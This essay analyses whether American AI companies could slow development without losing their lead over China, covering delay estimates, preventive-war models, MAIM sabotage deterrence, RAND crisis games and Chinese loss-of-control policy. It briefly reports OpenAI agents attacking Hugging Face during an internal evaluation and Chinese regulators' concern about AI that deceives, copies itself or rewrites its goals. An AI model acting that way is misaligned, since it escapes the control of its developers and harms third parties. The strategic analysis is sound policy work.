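In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The table below uses a lead of seven months and assumes that China does not slow at all, so F is zero. Its first three rows use estimates by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) models how much the steps that Amodei has taken or recommended would delay particular milestones. The table assumes that every leading American company takes each step.

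| Step by American companies | Delay | Lead left, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Start training the next model six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Almost 7 |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 6 to 6.5 |
| Wait 60–90 days instead | 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones | 5, then 2 to 3.5 |
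| Slow down by one year | 12 months | −5 |
| Slow down by two years | 24 months | −17 |

Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the 60–90 day wait generously assumes that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. Even so, the steps Amodei specifically proposes would fit within a seven-month lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for would exceed it by five to 17 months. If the lead were 12 months, the top of his range, a one-year slowdown would leave the two countries level and a two-year slowdown would put China a year ahead.

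In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the greatest risks come from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other is about to win. On his view, American companies would need to keep part of their lead in reserve, so they would have less than seven months to spend.

To gain a year or two, the United States must therefore either widen its lead or get China to slow down as well. Amodei wants to widen it by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access to datacentres, protecting companies' models from theft, and preventing distillation (training a model on another model's answers). But Kumari reports that Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years. Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm could appear within six to 12 months,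 so most of the extra time might arrive too late for the danger that worries him most.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. He would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, which would follow Amodei's rule.

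In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if China stopped too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would like Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If Amodei would not, fear of China explains only part of his opposition.

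### Does the follower keep going when the leader slows?

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, but they might not, because they seem to learn from American models. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models. If so, slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to learn from. mtslive's *America First* suggests that pacing American companies would probably also slow the development of openly available models elsewhere, but calls the idea speculation.

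How long American companies could slow down without falling behind depends on how much Chinese developers would slow as well. If Chinese developers slowed by half a month for every month that American companies did, a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months. For the lead to cover a two-year slowdown, Chinese developers would have to slow by at least 17 months out of 24, or about 70 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to plan around it.

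Stopping distillation, as Amodei proposes, should set Chinese companies back and widen the American lead. But companies that could no longer learn from American models would depend less on American progress, so a slowdown by American companies would slow them less.

*America First* also points out that companies can release models more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. Slower releases would protect the lead while giving Chinese developers less to copy. They would do less to prevent loss of control, because dangerous behaviour can begin before a company releases anything. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

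### How large a lead is enough?

In a December 2026 essay for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, Qian doubts that the time to slow down would ever come. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would widen the United States' lead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. Jake Sullivan's 2022 goal of keeping as large a lead as possible had the same problem, because nobody can ever say that a country has reached it.

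Qian thinks the fear of China is often based on weak evidence. Chinese models have trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people keep citing China's engineers, power stations or data as signs that it is catching up. She answers that 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web. If Americans treat every Chinese strength as a threat to their lead, she argues, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against slowing down however large the gap becomes.

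Amodei's defenders can reply that his rule does imply how large a lead is needed. A country that wants to slow down by 12 months and finish three months ahead needs a lead of 15 months. They can also say that he has not waited for a larger lead. Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait and delayed training its next model, and by Mowshowitz's account Amodei now says that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. By this argument, companies should give up some of the lead now and more as it grows. Congress could make that law by requiring longer waits whenever the measured lead passed a set size.

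I think this reply would work for a government that accepted Amodei's reasons for slowing down. But nobody knows how much time alignment research needs. Estimates range from Amodei's year or two to Lifland's many years, so the required lead could be from months to decades. Trump has shown no interest in using any of a lead to slow down. He and Amodei can support the same chip controls for opposite reasons, and the controls could succeed without a slowdown following.

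### Would a wider lead make China less willing to join?

Amodei's plan would lose some of the time it gains if widening the lead made China less willing to slow down. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. Beijing has not welcomed the plan so far. Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese response called it a "Cold War playbook".

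In theory, a wider American lead could make China more or less willing to sign an agreement, depending on whether the agreement freezes the gap or lets China catch up. Suppose China values being first at 100 and being behind for good at zero. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 30, so China would prefer an agreement worth 50 that preserves today's narrow gap. If American controls cut its chance of winning to 10 per cent, racing would be worth only 10, but an agreement that froze the new, wider gap might be worth 5, and China would refuse it. If the agreement still let China catch up, and so was still worth 50, China would have more reason to sign than before. But a government that had worked for years to widen its lead would probably not offer those terms.

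A wider lead should matter less for agreements that do not change the gap, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, after almost four years of American chip controls, so the controls did not prevent all cooperation. But a hotline does not weaken either side's position, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit on the pace of AI development.

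The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. The follower stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The model does not show how Chinese leaders think. But if it is roughly right, showing them detailed evidence from incidents like the one at Hugging Face could do more to bring China into a slowdown than another round of chip controls, and would reduce the American lead only slightly.

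## The case that a rival would act rather than stay behind

A follower that cannot persuade the leader to slow down may launch a preventive attack to stop it from becoming stronger later. It could corrupt the data that the leader's models learn from, cut the power to its datacentres, or fire missiles at them. Americans also discuss such attacks as an option for their own country. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has advised Washington to weigh strikes if China comes close to AGI first.

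A leader gains little by racing if followers would attack, and both sides may then prefer an agreed limit. Otherwise, the leader can pull ahead at much less risk and has less reason to negotiate.

### Why a state might attack while it still can

Wars are expensive, so two states in a dispute should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. A state that cannot trust a rising rival's promises may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast.

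Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 unit a year, such as influence over a region. Each values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit this year, so the discount factor d is 0.9. Holding the whole stake for ever is therefore worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The declining state has a probability p = 0.5 of winning a war this year, but only p′ = 0.05 next year. The winner keeps the whole stake for ever. War does each state damage of k = 1, equal to one year of the stake.

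If the declining state attacks now, it can expect p/(1 − d) − k, which is 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. Next year the rising state could expect 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 from a war, so it will accept no settlement worth less than that. At most 1.5 is left for the declining state, which is p′/(1 − d) + k. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and the declining state attacks. In general, it attacks if

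p/(1 − d) − k > 1 + d[p′/(1 − d) + k]

The two states could have avoided this war if the declining state had been able to believe a promise to split the stake equally forever. Each state expects 4 from fighting now and would get 5 from the permanent split, so both would prefer the split. But next year the rising state could get 8.5 by fighting, and it would have no reason to settle for 5.

The formula assumes that the declining state gets the best terms it can hope for next year. The last column below assumes the worst terms, in which the rising state concedes only what it must to avoid war.

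| Case | Attack now | Wait, then get the best terms | Wait, then get the worst terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| p′ = 0.05, k = 1 | 4 | 2.35 | 1 |
| p′ = 0.4, k = 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| p′ = 0.05, k = 3 | 2 | 4.15 | 1 |

When power shifts sharply and the losses from war are small, the declining state does better by attacking, whatever terms it expects. When its chance of winning falls only to 0.4, or the losses from war are three times as large, it waits if it expects good terms and attacks if it expects the worst.

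The inequality can be rearranged into a simpler test. The declining state attacks if the rising state's expected gain from war grows, after discounting, by more than the two states' combined losses from fighting. In the first case the growth is 0.9 × 8.5 − 4 = 3.65, and the combined losses are 2. This agrees with Powell's general result that no settlement can hold when power shifts by more than the two sides would lose by fighting. A smaller shift makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

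The example assumes that war settles the matter permanently, whereas an attack on datacentres might delay the leader by only a few months. It also assumes that both states know p and p′, but no government knows these values for AI. And k could take almost any value. The attacker loses very little in a covert cyberattack, but its losses in a nuclear war could exceed the entire stake, in which case even certain victory would not be worth it. The same government might therefore readily sabotage a training run but never consider bombing the datacentre running it.

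The example also assumes that neither side can stop the shift in power. But if AI progress causes the shift, the rising state can do more than promise not to use its strength. It can agree not to acquire that strength and let its rival verify that it hasn't. Suppose a verified limit kept the declining state's chance of winning a war at 0.5. An equal split would then be worth 5 to each state and a war now only 4, so the split would stay acceptable to both. A rising state that expects an attack can therefore want a limit even though it would give up a future advantage.

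Fearon doubts that AI would cause such a steep fall between nuclear powers. Returning to the subject thirty years later in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, he thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces or block its retaliation. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He says it is now more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

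If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower would keep a fairly high p′ on questions of survival and would have little need to attack. It could still lose ground on lesser questions, such as disputed territory, where a threat of nuclear war is harder to believe. Its leaders might also misjudge the danger. In another paper in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it actually arrives or what it does. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI could feel the same way.

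### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The rival could use a system it controlled against them, and losing control would put everyone in danger. Even a state that completely trusted its rival's intentions would have reason to fear an accident.

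A state can refuse to accept a disadvantage without attacking its rival. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks when a rival is rising, but they are weak evidence that governments will carry them out.

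The name MAIM echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder, which runs from the mildest action to the most severe:

1. Espionage against AI developers' offices, devices and internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that supply them.
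4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect the threat to work because AI projects are hard to protect. They think physical attacks would be unnecessary in most cases, because computer networks and disloyal employees offer easier ways in. A developer that buried its datacentre underground would need three to five times as long to build it and might spend several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A government that expects rivals to disable its project before completion has little reason to make a bid for dominance.

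Governments would show restraint partly because they also want to use AI for ordinary purposes. A rival that cannot tell a datacentre running consumer services from one training a dangerous model might sabotage both, so the owner of a consumer datacentre may let inspectors see what it does. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting, examining code on site and reporting only whether a project broke the rules, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Governments could also agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed open to retaliation. They could even install jointly operated off-switches.

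According to MAIM, then, fear leads to limits when each side can wreck the other's projects and both know it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They also expect states to break treaties not backed by the threat of force. In their scheme, sabotage both gives the leading state a reason to accept limits and punishes it for breaking them.

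### Would the threat of sabotage work?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is about deterrence over artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney distinguishes the prediction that threats of sabotage will restrain AI development from the recommendation that governments should try to make this happen. He collects several critics' objections to MAIM, with replies. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

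One objection is that nobody can say exactly when to attack, because AI improves gradually and no single event is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots do not know precisely what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably take more risks if they knew that none would. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show Washington where it was approaching a limit and leave time to negotiate.

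I think that reply works better for deterrence than for agreement. A government unsure what will provoke an attack may become more careful, but it cannot tell how much restraint would keep it safe. An agreement would have to define forbidden conduct fairly precisely, such as training runs above a certain size. Negotiators would then face the problem critics of MAIM have identified, that dangerous capability does not begin at any obvious size.

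Attackers also need good information. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that any government would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. He fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might attack because of a mistake. Delaney expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop China from following their technical work, but he concedes that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on it.

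The leader might also hide its projects in hardened underground datacentres or spread each training run across many sites. Delaney answers that computing power is highly concentrated today and that dispersing it would slow the leader down, giving China time to catch up. Mazarr thinks an attacker would already have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons.

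Hackers may need to reach only one training run to delay a company's next model. To stop the United States from leading, however, China would have to hold back every American company ahead of its own developers, and keep doing so as they rebuilt. MAIM is therefore more plausible against a single national project than against several companies with similar capabilities. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. The threat of sabotage might therefore encourage the leader to hurry.

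Even a successful attack might not achieve much. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American development by at least six months. If China kept working at full speed, a six-month delay would cut a seven-month American lead to one month. It would cut a 12-month lead only to six months, and American companies would be better prepared for the next attack. Delaney suggests that China could also plant malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, to make Washington stop trusting them for military work.

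Secrecy makes the effect of sabotage harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. That unpredictability also means an attacker may not know whether it caused a disappointing model. The victim may not know either, and a developer that blames an ordinary bug for its losses has received no warning to stop. A threat has to be visible to change a government's behaviour, but the sabotage that states can most safely carry out is usually hidden.

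The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so its government may see a limited attack as the beginning of a larger one. China would have good reason to fear retaliation, especially for strikes on American soil. Delaney replies that Washington would want to avoid a nuclear war more than it wanted to dominate China, so it would probably bargain. He thinks that if China was frightened enough to attack, it would probably also limit its own AI in return for American restraint. He acknowledges that American leaders might reject such a bargain because it looked like surrender.

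Threats of retaliation deter some attacks better than others. Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage large strikes, which a state could hardly carry out anonymously. A small cyberattack is harder to trace and less likely to justify a war. Retaliating in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it may gladly give up its own AI projects if its rival loses better ones.

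A government can therefore believe that its rival would carry out minor sabotage, but minor sabotage may not stop a determined leader. Missile strikes might, but a government has more reason to doubt that its rival would launch them. MAIM depends on attacks that are strong enough to matter and safe enough to use, and nobody has shown that such attacks exist against a large AI industry.

Delaney puts his own estimates on three steps of the argument, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

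| Step | Delaney's estimate | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

These figures are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney does not discuss what they imply about the risk of confrontation. If China's attacks succeed in 42 per cent of cases and Washington backs down in 25 per cent, then in the remaining 17 per cent China has done serious damage and Washington has not given way. A dangerous confrontation is therefore about two-thirds as likely as the threat working as intended.

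Which policies make sense also depends on whether one wants MAIM to work. According to Delaney, a supporter should place datacentres far from cities and should not give AI projects the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what the projects contain and disable them without missiles. Delaney says someone who prefers an American lead should harden the projects and commit to severe retaliation. Security weak enough to let a spy watch a project may also let the spy steal its model.

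### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Mueller describes three ways to discourage preventive attacks. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten an attacker with punishment, or make peace more attractive. Each changes a different number in the example of the declining state. With p′ = 0.05 and k = 1, attacking was worth 4 and waiting at most 2.35. If better defences cut the attacker's current chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, attacking would be worth only 2. Threats that raised the attacker's own cost from 1 to 3 would have the same effect. If the rising state shared enough technology to raise p′ to 0.25, waiting could be worth as much as 4.15.

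Protection is expensive, and the state has to pay for it in advance. It also has to be broad, because an attacker can choose any target that is still weak. Threats cost less for a country that already has a powerful military, but they may fail against attackers who expect to remain anonymous. An offer of peace makes peace more attractive only if the offer is credible, which brings back the commitment problem.

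*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, proposes a strategy centred on protection rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would do less lasting damage, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as these changed. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and it aims to avoid strategic disaster whichever course AI takes.

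In the example, a resilient AI industry gives China less to gain by attacking now, while better countermeasures leave the United States less exposed if it falls behind. The strategy could therefore make both countries less inclined to strike. It does not require anyone to identify when a rival's AI becomes intolerable, and it would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, gather better intelligence, and strengthen infrastructure, cybersecurity and disaster recovery. Mazarr argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, peace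 depended on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly threatening to attack first.

Mazarr's case depends on how quickly AI advances. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would have to make new products. On that path, a follower would have time to adapt and would face no single moment that called for a desperate attack. If automated research sped AI up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, a follower would have far less time. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden change might act on that belief even if it is wrong, though he sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials think this way.

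Resilience can also alarm a rival. Hospitals that can work through a cyberattack threaten nobody, but a leader that buries its datacentres may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance that no one could interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of such fortification could cause fear. A leader following the Rideout strategy would therefore do better to start with power grids, hospitals and communications, and to explain what it is building when it moves on to datacentres.

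Delaney suggests that the United States could make reassurance more credible through the rules governing its AI models. The rules would forbid the models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that safeguard. This would partly address the commitment problem, because the restriction would still apply after the balance of power had changed. But China would need proof that the rule was in every powerful model and that it worked, and Delaney thinks Washington may not want to constrain itself so tightly.

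A successful Rideout strategy could make mutual limits more or less likely. A country that can survive a period of inferiority risks less by signing an agreement that its rival might break. But it also has less to fear from a race, so it may see less need for an agreement. I think resilience would help most with limits that both governments already want for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of AI, but would do little to make them want limits.

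### What RAND's crisis exercises can show

No country has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have tried to learn from simulations. In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. According to RAND, a facilitator playing the national security adviser presents a crisis involving advanced AI. The players work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president.

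By Girven's count, RAND ran 52 of these two-hour exercises in a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing, an average of roughly 13 people per session.

In the Two Moonshots scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response than others did. The commitment problem would predict this, since a state has more reason to act now if it thinks its position will soon collapse. But the players were not randomly assigned their beliefs, and people who already favour confrontation may be quicker to believe that AGI would give a decisive lead.

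RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times, and players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In a real crisis, such as a datacentre failure, government officials might suspect a foreign power, a criminal group or the AI system itself, and a response suited to one could be useless or dangerous if another was responsible.

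Exercises like these can show which arguments persuade informed people under pressure and which plans a government lacks. Girven describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises cannot establish how likely a preventive attack is, because players risk nothing by recommending one and have only two hours to consider it. The prepared options may also influence the players' choices.

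Because the players act as American officials, the results are better evidence about debates in Washington than about decisions in Beijing. To test MAIM more directly, researchers could run games with separate American and Chinese teams over several rounds. One team could try to sabotage the other's AI project, and the targeted team would have to decide whether to stop, retaliate or continue in secret. If the teams often stopped and negotiated, that would be some evidence that threats can produce limits. The results might change considerably if the Chinese team consisted of people who had advised the Chinese government.

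## How China and states further behind see it

China's leaders say that people must always keep control of AI, but they reject American calls to slow its development. These positions are consistent if Beijing thinks that regulation can keep AI under control and that a slowdown would mainly protect the American lead. Most other countries have no prospect of leading in frontier AI, and their governments are working out how to cope with being far behind.

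### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese regulators wrote about losing control of AI two years before Amodei called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework left open the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The 2026 update describes AI as increasingly capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

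Senior leaders have since raised the same concern. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control of technology" if governance fell behind, as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports. President Xi Jinping gave a similar warning that month, and in July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

In May, Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers may hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed placing evaluators permanently inside companies, as Amodei wants.

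Xi's speeches set policy direction for the whole government, and the regulator's documents guide companies at home, so these statements are probably more than diplomacy. They show that Beijing considers losing control of AI a serious enough risk to plan for. But Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as "a powerful but governable technology", as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* puts it, and expect standards, testing and state oversight to contain its risks.

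Two government advisers defended this approach at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report, quotes Gao Wen as saying "development is paramount". Gao directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

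Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, raised a difficulty with Gao's proposal. The companies building the strongest models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems might take effect after the danger has begun. Aviation regulators, by contrast, know a good deal about how aircraft fail and can test a new one before it carries passengers.

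Some Chinese experts express more alarm than the official documents do. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

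### What the security minister fears

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, ranked the risks of AI in an essay published on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counts six risks, beginning with the threat to China's political system and ideology. Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to mass-produce rumours and propaganda cheaply. He also cited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that the ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen sharply, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

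Chen did not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). He also did not discuss the pace of AI development, according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, an Arabic version of an AFP report. His essay appeared the day after Amodei's, so he probably finished it too early to respond. Extinction is the more informative omission, because Chinese regulators had been writing about threats to human survival for at least a year.

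When Chinese officials call for human control, they may mean the Communist Party's control as well as humanity's. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) argues that the Party worries most about losing political control. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), thinks Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will never trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. If he is right, Beijing might still accept some limits, but it would be very wary of inspections that exposed Chinese data or networks.

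### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In a short reply to Amodei, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He did not address whether AI was advancing too quickly.

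State newspapers were blunter. *China Daily* called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before its guest list. *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. These editorials show the official mood but do not set policy.

Amodei openly linked slower AI development to tighter restrictions on selling chips to China, so Beijing did not have to guess at a hidden motive. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying American models. China's Commerce Ministry called that claim groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what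 cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

Chinese officials had held this view for some time. In January 2025, Guo said the Biden administration's final export rules were an attempt to maintain US hegemony and deprive developing countries of their right to technological progress, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Xi made a milder version of the argument in his July speech. After calling for human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted by The Daily Jagran (2026).

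Beijing's reading fits Amodei's plan well, but not every possible slowdown. If both countries obeyed a ceiling on capability, Chinese companies could catch up, which should appeal to a government that cared only about its rank. Chinese officials have answered the proposal Americans actually made, so their refusal is weak evidence of how they would answer a different one.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

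Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing and Washington understand AGI differently, according to the Russian report *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026). In his view, Americans see a winner-take-all contest, while Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if the United States gets there first, as happened with electric cars, smartphones and the internet. An expert quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025) likewise expected a lead of a few months to disappear quickly because the competitors are so close.

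The public evidence varies in authority, and some of it points in different directions.

| Evidence | Authority | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's statements that AI will decide whether China can compete globally | The highest, since he leads both the Party and the state | A determination to catch up and become self-sufficient |
| "AI Plus" targets for adoption | Very high, as State Council policy | Priority for using AI throughout the economy |
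| Chen's essay, which calls AI the main arena of technological competition | High on security, but from one ministry | Rivalry with the United States and fear of foreign models |
| Foreign Ministry reply to Amodei | Official, but addressed to foreigners | Opposition to the American proposal, with no technical goal |
| Gao Wen's remarks | An adviser who does not decide policy | Development first, with narrow restrictions |
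| Very large Chinese models such as Kimi K3 | Decisions by companies | An ability to compete near the frontier |

These sources describe a country trying hard to catch up and to put AI to use, but they do not show a national crash programme to build superintelligence. China could have a secret programme that does not appear in speeches, but it would need large numbers of the advanced chips that Chinese companies already lack. Reassurances in state media are weak evidence either way. In Lin and Chen's *From digital to embodied intelligence*, a *Global Times* interview, Gong says that China "isn't seeking competition with any nation", which is hard to reconcile with the security minister's essay.

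If Chan is right, Beijing doubts the second premise of the argument about permanent inferiority, that a gap could become irreversible. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to attack the leader's datacentres or to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Its main fear would be that American controls might last long enough to keep it there.

That confidence may weaken if AI progress speeds up. Chan described Chinese thinking in February 2026, before the release of Mythos and the acceleration that Amodei reports. A late starter could catch up in smartphones by studying existing ones, because smartphones did not design their successors. That approach might not work with AI that improves itself. At the Hong Kong forum, panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI systems that build their successors. Zilan Qian told Mint that people in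 American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour than Chinese researchers do, because the American models are more advanced. Chinese views could therefore change as Chinese models improve.

### How a follower prepares for lasting controls

China has responded to American controls by trying to make its own chips, releasing its models openly and seeking partners among developing countries.

Chen wants China to achieve independence in key technologies, including advanced chips. The case for independence holds even while Washington allows some sales, because it could stop them. Suppose imported chips would save a Chinese developer 40 units of money compared with domestic ones, but a cut-off would cost it 100. The developer should rely on imports only if it puts the chance of a cut-off below 40 per cent. Washington has changed its controls repeatedly since 2022, so a cautious planner could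 easily put the chance higher. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia.

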